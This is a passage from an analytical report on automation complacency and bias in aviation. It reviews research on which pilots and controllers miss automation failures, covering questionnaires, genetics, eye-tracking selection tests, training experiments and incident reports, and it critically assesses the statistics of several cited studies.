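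Cognitive ability is the predictor most likely to last, since it usually changes little from month to month. It explained 9% to 15% of the variation in the simulation, which is useful but adds little for an airline that already tests applicants for it.

### Whether vigilance is innate

Even a perfectly stable difference in vigilance need not be innate, since years of practice or a long-standing sleep problem could also make one person reliably more watchful than another. To estimate the influence of genes, researchers usually compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half on average. If identical twins' scores correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.35, a simple estimate of heritability would be twice the difference, or 50%. Genetic differences would then account for half the variation within the group studied, which does not mean that half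 of any one person's vigilance is fixed.

The best evidence concerns everyday inattention. *Genetics of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* reports an average heritability of 74% across 37 twin studies of ADHD or of inattention and hyperactivity. *Brain asymmetry and its association with inattention and heritability during neurodevelopment*, a 2025 study of 304 identical and 424 fraternal twin pairs, estimates the heritability of inattention scores at 61%. But these studies measured symptoms, and someone who loses their keys and forgets appointments may still be good at spotting a signal on a screen.

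Fewer studies have used performance tests, and their estimates are mostly lower. *The IMAGE project* describes results from 400 twin pairs showing a moderate genetic influence on reaction time and on the ability to hold back a response. In *Impulsive and Omission Errors*, a family study connected with ADHD, the heritability of missed targets was 35% to 37% on two parts of one test and 66% on another. Relatives usually share a home as well as genes, which can inflate estimates from families. A 2024 twin study, *Heritability of cognitive and emotion processing during functional MRI*, found genetic influence on some patterns of brain activity linked to sustained attention, but these patterns don't directly measure how many signals a person would catch.

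Genes therefore probably contribute to differences in vigilance, as they do to many mental abilities, and Skitka's conjecture was reasonable. But these studies used symptom scores, brain scans or short tests rather than an hour-long watch for rare signals, so they don't show how much genes affect the kind of monitoring pilots do.

*The IMAGE project* also explains why unreliable tests hide genetic effects. Identical twins' scores can't be expected to match more closely than one person's scores on two occasions, so a retest correlation of 0.8 limits the measured heritability to 80%. The retest correlation for missed targets on the continuous performance test is 0.42, which would limit the measured heritability to 42%, however strongly genes influenced the underlying ability. The same unreliability would make it harder for an airline to select vigilant pilots, because it can select only for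 the part of vigilance that its test measures.

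## Studies of who misses automation failures

A vigilance test shows who misses signals when monitoring alone, but an airline needs to know who will miss a failure when a computer is also supposed to be monitoring. Pilots seem to differ in this respect. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reports that in one of Riley's experiments, a third of the pilots kept using an automated system the whole time it was failing. Researchers have tried to identify such people in advance from their attitudes, personality, abilities and genes.

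### The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, developed the questionnaire that most later studies have used. They distinguished complacent behaviour from the potential for it, and a questionnaire can measure only the potential. A pilot who trusts automation too much may still monitor it well, and miss failures only when the trust coincides with another condition, such as a heavy workload, tiredness or unfamiliar equipment.

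The researchers wrote 100 statements about automation, drawing on pilots' incident reports, earlier questionnaires about computers, and conversations with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the subject chose 20 of them, including four fillers that don't count towards the score. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so scores run from 16 to 80. The 139 undergraduates who first completed the questionnaire averaged about 58, and according to Gawron, another 175 gave similar results.

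Most of the statements are about everyday technology of the time, and few concern aircraft. One is about whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank clerk, and another is about whether they would rely on a video recorder's timer to tape an important programme.

Attitudes of this kind seem to last. When 44 of the students completed the questionnaire again by post three months later, their two scores correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.42 for missed targets on the attention test in the previous section. People who return a questionnaire may be unusually consistent, but the gap is large. On this evidence, the questionnaire does better than vigilance tests on two of the conditions for selection, a lasting difference between people and a repeatable score.

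It is less clear what the total score measures. Singh and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.90, which would mean that people who agree with one favourable statement about automation strongly tend to agree with the others. But their own factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, rules this out. The highest possible consistency, α, depends on the number of items, k, and on the eigenvalue of the strongest pattern in the answers, λ:

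α ≤ k/(k − 1) × (1 − 1/λ)

With 16 scored items and the reported eigenvalue of 3.05, α cannot exceed about 0.72. In 2019, researchers gave 12 of the items to 475 people and found an α of 0.74, which is much more plausible than 0.90. The questionnaire probably measures several loosely related opinions, so two people with the same score may trust quite different machines.

Singh and colleagues developed the complacency potential questionnaire without testing whether high scorers miss more automation failures. In a separate 1993 paper, they compared people's complacency potential and how energetic they felt with how well they monitored automation. Prinzel describes the relationship they found as modest.

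### Complacency, boredom and absent-mindedness

A NASA team examined the link again in 2001 (summarised by both Gawron and Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*). Forty undergraduates did much the same tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks as in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The reliability of the automated routine was again constant for some students and variable for others. Each student completed two 40-minute sessions, a day apart.

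The students also filled in the complacency questionnaire and two others. The Boredom Proneness Scale has 28 yes-or-no items, including one about how easily the person concentrates. The Cognitive Failure Questionnaire asks how often in the past six months the person has made each of 25 everyday slips, such as failing to notice a signpost.

The team divided the students into high and low scorers on the complacency questionnaire. High scorers were worse at detecting automation failures, but only when the routine's reliability was constant. (Gawron's summary omits this condition.) The pattern fits Singh's idea that complacency potential does harm only in certain circumstances. But if the groups were of similar size, only about ten high scorers used a routine with constant reliability, so the finding depends on very few people.

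High scorers also made tracking errors almost twice as large as those of low scorers. Complacency doesn't explain this well, because someone who neglects the automated gauges should have more attention left for tracking. Perhaps the high scorers were less skilled at the simulator or tried less hard. Either could have caused them to miss failures even if they didn't trust the automation too much.

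The three traits are also hard to separate. Complacency scores correlated at 0.60 with boredom proneness and 0.71 with absent-mindedness, and those two correlated with each other at 0.72. There is no obvious reason why people who overlook signposts, a sign of absent-mindedness, should prefer cash machines to bank clerks, a sign of complacency. In the 2019 sample, complacency scores correlated at only 0.54 with a direct measure of trust in machines, which should be much more closely related to complacency than the other two traits are.

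Some of the NASA figures are also hard to reconcile. Dividing people into high and low groups normally weakens a correlation. Yet the reported difference in boredom between the two groups (25.9 against 14.9, F = 67) implies a correlation of about 0.8, well above the 0.60 the team reported for the undivided scores.

*An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (DeVries, 2001), a master's thesis by a member of the NASA team, examined the same three traits and also concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent. It probably describes the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

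For *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots*, Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at a major American airline about how easily they became bored and about complacent practices with automation. Pilots who were more prone to boredom reported more of these practices. This correlation can't establish Bhana's conclusion that boredom proneness affects complacency. Pilots who admit to being easily bored may also be more willing to admit mistakes, which would link the answers even if boredom did no harm in the cockpit. The survey also can't count failures that pilots never noticed.

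### Confidence in one's own monitoring

Prinzel's other 2002 report, which recounts the Detroit crash, is mainly about self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a particular task. All 30 participants had taken part in earlier vigilance experiments. Six were certified to fly under visual flight rules and 20 were working towards a private licence, but none was described as an airline pilot.

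The participants spent half an hour watching pairs of lines on a screen for a slightly taller pair, which appeared once a minute. They then rated their confidence without being told how well they had done. Prinzel divided them into a more confident half and a less confident half. The two halves had about the same vigilance scores. A week later, the participants began four half-hour sessions of tracking, managing fuel and monitoring an imperfect automated routine.

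Prinzel scored detection with a measure called A′, here the average of the hit rate and the percentage of non-signals that a person correctly ignored. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The more confident half averaged 0.89 and the less confident half 0.74. If false alarms were negligible, the two groups caught about 78% and 48% of the failures, respectively. The less confident participants had particular trouble when the routine's reliability was constant.

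Two groups with similar vigilance scores therefore performed very differently once automation was involved, which suggests that a vigilance test alone would miss something important. The result doesn't show that vigilance is irrelevant, since Prinzel deliberately matched the groups on it.

However, the reported difference is implausibly large. With 15 people in each group, an F of 247.8 means the group averages differed by almost six standard deviations. Practically everyone in the more confident half would have outperformed everyone in the other half. A short confidence questionnaire would rarely separate people this cleanly, so the analysis may contain an error.

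Confidence also had a drawback. When the work became harder, participants could hand the tracking over to automation. None of the more confident participants did so, compared with 87% of the others. The more confident group found the work more demanding as a result, and Prinzel reports that they performed worse than the less confident group when workload was high.

If easy and hard periods took up equal time, the less confident group must have missed most failures in the easy periods, since they did better in the hard periods and still had a much lower average. They may have missed these failures because they were still tracking by hand then, and they did rate the easy periods as more demanding than the hard ones. Still, the result complicates any simple explanation in which harder work makes people complacent.

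The result is hard to use for selecting pilots, because a pilot who monitors automation closely but refuses its help when busy isn't clearly safer than one who monitors it less closely but accepts its help. Asking applicants how confident they are would also be no more reliable than asking whether they feel accountable. The experiment doesn't show that training should make pilots more confident, because Prinzel measured existing differences in confidence and did not try to change them.

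### Asking about monitoring directly

The 2019 paper that set out the three elements of complacency also introduced a new questionnaire. Its developers thought that the 1993 version asked too much about trust and too little about monitoring, and that it referred to some outdated technology. They wrote ten new statements and gave them to 475 people recruited online.

The answers fell into two almost unrelated sets. Five statements were about using automation to reduce one's workload. The other five were about monitoring it, such as whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. Participants also said how often they would monitor automation when very busy in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car.

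Only the statements about monitoring helped much in predicting the answers. People with a more relaxed attitude to monitoring said they would do less of it, and the simple correlation in the paper's tables is −0.38. The paper's summary gives the correlation as −0.42, but that figure comes from a regression. Scores on the old complacency questionnaire had almost no relationship with imagined monitoring (−0.08).

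Unsurprisingly, people who consider monitoring a waste of time say they would monitor less. Both answers describe the same attitude, and participants gave them in one sitting. No automation failed, so nobody could miss a failure. The developers recommended comparing the questionnaire with real monitoring, for instance by tracking people's eyes. They also noted that professionals who work with dangerous equipment might answer differently from their participants, who mostly knew everyday automation such as car navigation.

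The new statements could be a problem in a job application because applicants can easily guess which answers an airline would want. Those answers are harder to guess for the old statements about cash machines, but these have less to do with monitoring an aircraft.

Broad personality tests might avoid some of this difficulty because they don't mention automation. *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems* describes an experiment with 48 people on a simulator similar to NASA's. People low in conscientiousness, high in openness or low in agreeableness were more likely to be complacent. The result for conscientiousness is plausible, even though conscientiousness barely predicted performance on the vigilance test in the previous section. People taking that test had only one thing to do, whereas someone working with automation has to choose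 whether to keep checking it.

However, the researchers compared five traits with several outcomes, including a complacency questionnaire, task performance and recordings of brain activity. With so many comparisons and so few people, some relationships could easily appear by chance. Some of the evidence for complacency was again self-reported.

### One gene and a faulty aid

A gene test doesn't depend on honest answers. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) examined the DBH gene. Its enzyme converts dopamine into norepinephrine, both of which carry signals in the brain, so people with a less active enzyme should have relatively more dopamine.

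The researchers tested the genes of 795 people and selected 100 based on their variants at two points in the gene. Fifty had a combination linked to low enzyme activity, and fifty had one linked to high activity. All participants were 28 or younger.

In each round, participants had ten seconds to identify the most dangerous of three enemy units on a map and choose the right artillery unit to attack it. They completed the first 50 rounds by themselves. An automated aid then recommended a choice in every round. Its recommendations were correct in all of the next 50 rounds and in 80% of the 200 after that. The researchers had told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. Before deciding, participants could click a button to see the distances they needed to check the recommendation.

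| Average share of correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| With the always-correct aid | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| With the 80% aid, when it was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| With the 80% aid, when it was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Over the 40 rounds with wrong advice, people in the low-activity group made about five mistakes each and people in the high-activity group about ten, a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with low enzyme activity would do better than one with high activity about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the gene made no difference. That would be an unusually large effect for a single gene, but the gene would still be a poor guide to how any one applicant would perform.

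The two groups did about equally well without the aid, so the low-activity group wasn't simply better at reading the map. The groups were also equally accurate when the aid was right, so the low-activity group wasn't avoiding wrong advice by rejecting all advice. When the aid was wrong, the low-activity group did slightly better than it had without the aid, while the high-activity group did seven percentage points worse. Everyone worked without the aid first, so practice probably hid some of the harm that wrong advice did to both groups.

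Both groups seldom clicked the button when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the low-activity group clicked more than twice as often as the high-activity group. Participants couldn't have known in advance which advice was wrong, so people who checked out of habit would have checked correct advice just as often. The most likely explanation is that participants saw on the map that something didn't fit and then clicked to make sure. If so, the groups differed in how readily they noticed a contradiction. Some of the Berlin students also failed to notice one, even with the right readings in front of them.

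Parasuraman and colleagues think the gene probably acts through working memory. Dopamine affects working memory in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions. A person with more dopamine there might update the information they hold in mind more quickly, leaving more of the ten seconds to consider the recommendation. The researchers had previously linked the gene to performance on a simple memory task, but in this experiment they measured neither dopamine nor working memory, so the explanation remains untested.

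Small studies of single genes can easily mislead. If a genetic variant explained 1% of the differences between people, a study of 100 people would detect it only about one time in six, and only when chance made the effect look about four times as large as it was. If researchers mostly published the positive results, readers would overestimate the gene's importance. Parasuraman and colleagues note that studies had linked COMT, another gene that affects dopamine, to working memory, but that later meta-analyses found the associations weak and inconsistent.

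The main DBH result, on decisions after wrong advice, is clearly statistically significant. The reported F gives a p of about .0004 and fits the spread of scores in the paper. Other figures are less reassuring. For decision time, the paper reports an F of 62.7 with a p of .01, but an F that large would give a far smaller p.

The choice of participants also makes the gene look more useful than it would be in practice. The gene accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy after wrong advice among these 100 people, but the researchers chose people with combinations at opposite ends of the range. The share would probably be smaller among ordinary applicants, many of whom would have intermediate combinations. Parasuraman and colleagues want the result repeated, preferably in larger samples, before anyone draws firm conclusions about using genes for selection or training.

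Even a confirmed result might not justify genetic testing. If the gene does work through working memory, an airline could test working memory directly. That test would also reflect other genes, education and practice, which all affect how well an applicant would do the job.

### Working memory

The evidence on working memory is mixed. Parasuraman and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which working memory predicted how effectively people used automation in a simulated air defence task. But a thesis that tested younger and older adults on a targeting task, to examine the effects of age-related differences in working memory capacity, found that capacity did not predict complacency. The two age groups did not differ significantly in complacency either.

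The design of the aid made more difference. Both age groups were more complacent when the automation demanded less of their working memory. The results may differ because a good memory helps when a person has to compare several pieces of information quickly, as in the gene experiment, but offers little advantage when the aid has already done most of that work. Alternatively, the thesis may have missed a real but modest effect, and it does not claim to have disproved a role for working memory.

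If the effect depends on the aid, selection becomes harder, because a pilot's career may span several generations of cockpit equipment. A test that predicts errors with today's system might not predict errors with its replacement.

Working memory also overlaps with general intelligence. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a large twin study in which intelligence was more closely related to the ability to update working memory than to two other mental control skills. An airline's aptitude tests may therefore already select partly for working memory.

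### Trust, skill and vigilance

A pilot might accept a false fire message because he trusts such messages and doesn't check the other indicators. He might also check them but misread them, or know what to check but have stopped paying attention after several quiet hours. The error is the same in each case, but a trust questionnaire would help identify only the pilot who trusts too readily. Identifying the pilot who misreads the indicators requires a test of skill, and identifying the one whose attention has lapsed requires a test of vigilance.

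Trust in machines and attitudes to monitoring seem largely separate. In the 2019 sample, a general tendency to trust machines correlated at only 0.16 with a relaxed attitude to monitoring. The 1993 questionnaire correlated at 0.54 with trust and hardly at all with attitudes to monitoring, so studies that use it may measure trust more than complacency.

In the gene experiment, people who trusted the aid less checked it more often (a correlation of −0.64), but their lower trust may have been a result of checking rather than its cause. Both groups had trusted the aid equally when its advice was always right, and they differed only after working with the imperfect version. People who checked that version more would have discovered more of its errors, which could have lowered their trust. Selecting distrustful applicants might therefore not select better monitors.

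Researchers can separate skill from the other explanations by measuring how people perform without an aid, as the gene experiment did. That experiment revealed less about vigilance, because participants faced a new decision at least every ten seconds and the aid was wrong once in five rounds. People who notice such frequent errors may not notice one that comes after months of correct advice. Prinzel's self-efficacy experiment took vigilance into account, but its results don't show whether the less confident group missed failures because they trusted the automation too much or because they found it harder to manage three tasks at once.

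A more convincing study would measure trust, unaided skill and vigilance on one day, then expose the same people to missing and false alerts on another. It would also need to repeat the test months later, because NASA's two experiments each observed people working with automation on only two days.

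## Selection tests and training fitted to the individual

An airline that could measure how well a person monitors automation could turn away applicants with low scores, or hire them and give them extra training. Turning people away requires a more accurate test, because a wrong score can deprive someone of a career, whereas unnecessary training takes an hour or two in a simulator. The test would also have to add to what the airline's existing tests predict.

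### What selection tests measure now

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tests applicants for pilot and air traffic controller training, including those applying to Lufthansa. In *Towards a model of human monitoring performance*, Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff write that the first round covers memory, spatial orientation, concentration, attention, numerical ability, English, mechanical understanding and personality. They do not list vigilance. They class mental arithmetic as a test of attention and concentration, but it keeps applicants busy, whereas someone monitoring automation may have nothing to do for an hour.

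Selectors usually score such tests by counting right and wrong answers and timing responses. These scores are only indirect evidence of what an applicant was attending to, as Gayraud, Eißfeldt and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the Development of the Eye Movement Conflict Detection Test*. DLR's psychologists therefore tried recording applicants' eye movements.

### The German monitoring test

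Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder (2012), in *How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers*, wanted to identify people who monitor an automated system closely enough to notice errors in time and take over if it fails. They built a simplified traffic simulation that requires no knowledge of flying, in which the task is to match a set of values to their targets. Applicants watched the automation do this for five minutes, then did it themselves for five minutes. The display stayed frozen for the first 12 seconds of each run so they could orient themselves.

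The researchers decided in advance which parts of the screen mattered at each moment. They divided the run into four kinds of phase: orientation (the frozen start), anticipation (when a person could foresee the automation's next action), detection (when the action took place) and recheck (when it finished). An eye tracker recorded each fixation, a brief pause in which the eye takes in detail. The researchers then calculated what share of each person's fixations fell on the relevant areas and how long the person looked at them.

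Ninety applicants aged 17 to 26 took part for €20 each and were promised that the results would not affect their applications. The table shows how their gaze correlated with their later control of the traffic, with signs reversed so that a positive correlation means better control.

| Gaze while the automation was in control | Correlation with later manual control |
|---|---|
| Share of fixations on relevant areas, whole run | 0.21 |
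| Share of fixations on relevant areas, detection phases | 0.30 |
| Time looking at relevant areas, orientation phase | 0.33 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.33, accounts for only about 11% of the variation in manual control, and it may be partly due to chance. Hasse and colleagues measured gaze in three ways, over the whole run and in each of four kinds of phase, but report only three of the 15 possible correlations. The 0.33 would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for 15 tests if it came from all 90 applicants, but a related comparison in the paper includes only 64.

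A bigger limitation is that the automation never failed. The researchers told applicants that it controlled the traffic ideally and that they should learn its rules before taking over. Applicants who looked in the right places were preparing for the second half of the exercise and had no reason to check the automation for errors. The experiment therefore shows that people who watch well learn to do a task better. That matters when a pilot has to take over, but noticing the need to take over is a different skill.

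### Overlap with existing tests

The participants were real applicants, so Bruder and colleagues could compare the applicants' gaze with their scores on DLR's ordinary tests. They used the middle two of four scenarios because the easiest and the most complex did not distinguish well between applicants.

| Correlation with share of fixations on relevant areas | Second scenario | Third scenario |
|---|---|---|
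| Mental arithmetic | 0.36* | 0.54* |
| Concentration | 0.25 | 0.42* |
| Visual memory | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Memory for spoken clearances | 0.20 | 0.18 |

\* Statistically significant.

The links with arithmetic and concentration give some reassurance that the eye tracker measured attention. An airline with a good concentration test therefore already has part of the information, since the two measures correlate at 0.54 and share about 29% of their variance. Bruder and colleagues still favour a separate monitoring test, because gaze was consistently related to manual control and the ordinary tests were not. The sample for this comparison was probably small. A correlation of 0.27 would be significant among 90 people, and the table's pattern of significance fits a group of roughly 40 to 50. In a group that size, the true value behind the 0.54 could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

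Applicants who monitored well also scored higher on conscientiousness and lower on tolerance of ambiguity than those who monitored badly. Their attitudes to technology made no difference, although the researchers had expected them to. This may be weak evidence about complacency in general, since trusting this particular automation was entirely reasonable.

### Adding automation failures

DLR's team then turned the simulation into a selection test called the Monitoring Test (MonT). *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators* (Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues, 2015) describes its development. The team planned to include failures that people had to detect.

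It was not obvious which phases to score. The 2012 results supported scoring orientation and detection. Hasse and Bruder (2015), in *Eye-Tracking measurements and their link to a normative model of monitoring behaviour*, found that applicants for air traffic control training concentrated most on the relevant areas during orientation and anticipation, and recommended considering those phases separately. The two findings concern different questions, because a phase in which nearly every applicant looks in the right place may be essential to the job but useless for choosing between applicants.

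Bruder, Weber and Hasse (2016) reported in *To look and (not) see* that when the task included failures, gaze did differ between people who caught them and people who missed them. In *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection*, Hasse and Bruder found that the most useful measure depended on the moment. They list the number and length of fixations, the total time spent looking at an area, and the time taken to first look at it.

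The most relevant study, *What the eyes reveal* (Bruder and Hasse, 2020), recorded 101 people monitoring a system that failed at irregular intervals. Eye movements correctly predicted about 75.6% of failure detections. People who caught a failure had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, especially just before and during the failure.

This is the closest the DLR work comes to automation bias, but the eye movements were recorded in the same few moments as the failure. The result therefore shows that people who are looking at the right place when something breaks tend to notice. It doesn't show whether an applicant's gaze during selection predicts a missed failure months later, which is what a selector needs to know. The 75.6% is also hard to judge without knowing how many failures people caught. If they caught three quarters of them, guessing "detected" every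 time would be right about as often.

Recording an applicant's gaze may give a steadier score than counting the failures they catch, because a short test has room for only a few failures, while the applicant makes hundreds of fixations. Gaze can also help explain a miss. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, an experiment in a simulated control tower, sorted 312 missed warnings from 26 people into three kinds: 108 cases of ordinary blindness to the warning, 109 in which people looked at it but failed to see it, and 95 in which they misinterpreted it. A test that rewarded applicants simply for looking at the right part of the screen could give full marks for many misses of the second and third kinds.

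The remaining step is to follow applicants into their jobs. *Differences between experts and novices in the monitoring of automated systems* (Bruder and Hasse, 2019) compared experienced people with novices. Such a comparison can show whether a test reflects professional skill, but not which novices will acquire it. To find that out, researchers would have to test applicants, leave the scores unused, and count the automation failures those people miss a few years later. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have done this for airline pilots, controllers or drone operators. Drone operators would be good candidates, since many spend long shifts watching automation.

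### What a useful test could achieve

An illustrative example shows how much an airline might gain if such a study succeeded. Suppose a monitoring test has a predictive validity of 0.3, scores follow a normal curve, and the airline hires the top half of its applicants. The average test score in the top half is 0.80 standard deviations above the average for all applicants, so their later monitoring should be better by:

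0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 standard deviations

The chance that a newly hired pilot belongs to the better half of all applicants rises from 50% to 60%, so 40 out of 100 would still come from the worse half. An airline with ten applicants for every place could gain more by hiring only the top tenth, which would raise average performance by about 0.53 standard deviations.

A better test might look no more valid than this one, because later performance is so hard to measure. Suppose the true correlation between monitoring ability and later detection of failures is 0.5. The test has a reliability of 0.8, but each pilot's later performance is measured on only one or two rare failures, and the reliability of that measure is 0.3. The correlation a researcher would expect to observe is:

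0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.24

A researcher could easily dismiss the test because of this result. A study needs about 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, compared with about 30 for a correlation of 0.5. The researcher could instead measure performance more reliably, but raising the reliability from 0.3 to 0.8 would take more than nine times as many failures per pilot. Real flights will never supply that many, so a validation study would have to use simulators, where pilots who meet a dozen failures soon start expecting the next one.

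### Applicants whom the airline has already screened

An airline can normally observe only the people it hires, which also makes a selection test look less valid than it is. If an airline used a test with a validity of 0.3 to hire the top fifth of applicants and then checked the test on those hires, the correlation would shrink to about 0.15, because their scores would all be fairly high and would vary less. DLR's researchers partly avoided this problem by inviting applicants whether or not they had passed selection.

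Earlier screening also limits what a new test can add. Suppose an airline's concentration test and a new monitoring test each have a validity of 0.3 and correlate with each other at 0.5, close to the highest figure in DLR's comparison. The best combination of the two has a validity of about 0.35. Hiring the top half of applicants on the combined score would improve average performance by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for the concentration test alone. If the two tests were unrelated, the combined validity would be 0.42. An airline should therefore check whether the monitoring test measures something new before it buys eye trackers.

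### Faking, fairness and the law

Questionnaires about complacency are easy to fake, but applicants can also prepare for a test of performance. In DLR's 2012 experiment they had no reason to, because the result couldn't affect their chances. In a real selection process, a coaching company would soon work out which parts of the screen to look at. In *Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, Barzantny (2024) gave an adapted version of the monitoring test to 60 novices. With practice, they detected failures more accurately and looked around more strategically, improving mostly early in the test. Giving every applicant a practice session would reduce the advantage of those who had paid for one.

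A test can also be unfair if it predicts performance well for one group and badly for another. DLR's 2012 sample was 82% male and included only about 16 women, far too few to check for this. Under US civil-rights law, an employer whose test screens out a disproportionate share of one sex or ethnic group has to show that the test is related to the job. A validation study would be the obvious evidence, but monitoring tests lack one. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars medical examinations before a job offer, and an attention test that clinicians use to help diagnose ADHD might count as one.

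The law is stricter about genes. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers with at least 15 workers to base hiring decisions on genetic information or, with narrow exceptions, to request it. Germany's Genetic Diagnostics Act goes further in one respect by forbidding employers to accept the results of an earlier genetic test that an applicant offers. An airline in either country therefore couldn't select pilots by their DBH variant even if larger studies confirmed the 2012 result.

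### Feedback on a person's own monitoring

A test score that is too uncertain to justify rejecting someone might still show what that person should practise. An instructor could replay a recording of a pilot's gaze and point out a display the pilot had neglected for two minutes. The instructor would need to know where the pilot should have been looking.

Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, show why this is difficult. They recorded 19 first officers from a US airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and made deliberate mistakes, such as calling for the flaps at about 190 knots when the limit for that setting was 170. At other times, air traffic control gave a clearance that the aircraft could hardly meet.

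Pilots who dealt with these problems successfully looked more at the display that held the relevant information, which was the primary flight display (showing speed, height and attitude) for some problems and the map for others. Zaal and colleagues therefore question how far anyone can identify and train a fixed pattern of eye movements. Using feedback to teach every pilot the same ideal scan could worsen the monitoring of pilots who already adapt their scan to the problem.

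Instructors' intuitions may not be a good guide either. Instructor pilots at the airline expected first officers to look more at the primary flight display when it showed the flight director, a symbol that indicates how to steer. In the recordings, the first officers tended to look at it less. This supports using an eye tracker in training, but the study did not test whether feedback from one helps. Halfway through the study, the pilots took a one-hour course on monitoring, which consisted of slides and discussion with a trainer. The researchers used the gaze data to analyse the pilots' behaviour.

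Barzantny came closer to testing this kind of training. In her second experiment, 139 novices monitored automated air traffic. Some had the relevant information highlighted on the screen, some learned a strategy for directing their attention, and a control group had neither. Highlighting changed the effect of practice significantly more than the strategy did. People looked at the relevant information more often and found it easier to anticipate failures, even when they also had to control something by hand.

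So guiding attention can help people catch automation failures, at least in a simulation where the designers know what will fail. It is harder to highlight the right gauge for a fault that nobody has foreseen. The help also wasn't fitted to the individual, since everyone in the highlighting group received it. Nineteen people repeated the test after about four months, and their performance had changed little or not at all. That is encouraging, but 19 people are too few to show reliably whether the highlighting had a lasting effect.

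Barzantny suggests that artificial intelligence could eventually classify how each trainee scans a display and adapt the training to it. Testing this would require giving one group of trainees feedback on their own gaze and another group feedback on someone else's, and exposing both to the same surprise failures. Without the second group, any improvement might come just from spending more time thinking about where to look.

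### NASA's self-regulation training

Feedback on gaze shows people where their attention went. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center tried giving people feedback on whether they were attentive at all. They wanted to teach people to recognise and control their own level of engagement, to prevent what the researchers called hazardous states of awareness, such as boredom, inattention and complacency.

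Prinzel describes an experiment with 18 people, in three groups of six, who did the tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks used in the complacency research. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain waves (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and a computer turned these into a six-level index of engagement. If the index fell more than one standard deviation below a person's baseline, the computer made the tracking task harder to re-engage the person. If it rose more than one standard deviation above, the computer took over the tracking. Between those limits, the person tracked by hand at an easy setting.

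The trained group had two half-hour sessions. In the first, the screen showed them their engagement level, and they tried to keep it at one of the two middle levels. In the second, they heard a tone from time to time, guessed their current level, and then learned how close they were. All of them reached 70% correct. Throughout the training, they also received feedback on their tracking accuracy. A second group had the same sessions with false feedback, and a control group had none.

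| Mean result afterwards | Trained | False feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 2.03 | 7.77 | 6.62 |
| Tracking error just after a change of mode | 9.87 | 16.89 | 15.43 |
| Changes of mode | 19.0 | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| Workload rating | 38.0 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

The trained group did better on every measure, but the difference in overall tracking error is suspiciously large. At about seven standard deviations, it implies that practically anyone with an hour's training would beat everyone without it. The difference just after a change of mode, about 1.7 standard deviations, is more believable. It may also be more relevant to flying, because pilots sometimes have to take over from the automation abruptly.

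It isn't clear whether learning about their brain waves helped the trained group. Only that group received accurate feedback on its tracking, and that alone could have made it track better. To separate the two explanations, a study would need a group that saw its true tracking scores but nothing about its engagement.

Most importantly for automation bias, none of these results concerns noticing an automation error. In the journal version, Prinzel, Pope and Freeman explain that the two other tasks stayed automatic and contained a single automation failure. But Prinzel's detailed results cover tracking, workload, brain waves and changes of mode, not how many people noticed the failure. One failure could hardly have shown whether the training helped people notice errors. If all six trained people and only two of the six untrained people had noticed it, the difference would still have fallen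 just short of statistical significance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .06).

A second NASA experiment did measure how people responded to a failure. Twelve men flew a desktop flight simulator three times, and an instrument failed 26 minutes into each flight: first the altimeter, then the artificial horizon, then the vertical speed indicator. During the second flight, four of them stopped after 18 minutes to do five minutes of mental exercises, using software designed for people with ADHD or brain injuries. Another four did a dull vigilance task instead, to check whether any change of activity would help, and the last four kept flying.

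Reaction times to the failures differed between the groups, but the overall difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .053). Follow-up tests found a significant difference between the men who did the exercises and those who kept flying. Each group had only four people, so one quick or slow person could have produced that difference. Several of the men were also still learning to use the simulator, which the researchers said kept them unusually alert.

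Even if the effect is real, it is on how fast people responded to a broken instrument, not on whether they rejected an automated aid's bad advice. The exercises also ended only three minutes before the second failure. Exercises that wake a pilot up for a few minutes could be useful on a long flight, but the crew would have to keep repeating them, and a pilot doing them would not be watching the instruments.

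## Accident records and airline training practice

Incident and accident records describe errors made on real flights, where lives depend on the outcome, as they do not in experiments. But analysts have to work out the causes of these errors afterwards, usually from one flight at a time, whereas experiments can separate the causes.

### What pilots report

Pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In 1994, Mosier, Skitka and Korte analysed reports from this system in which they suspected that crews had relied too much on automation. They judged that 77% of these incidents involved a probable vigilance failure, meaning that the crew apparently stopped watching something they should have watched. This doesn't mean that their attention had declined over a long period of monitoring, or that they were less vigilant than other pilots.

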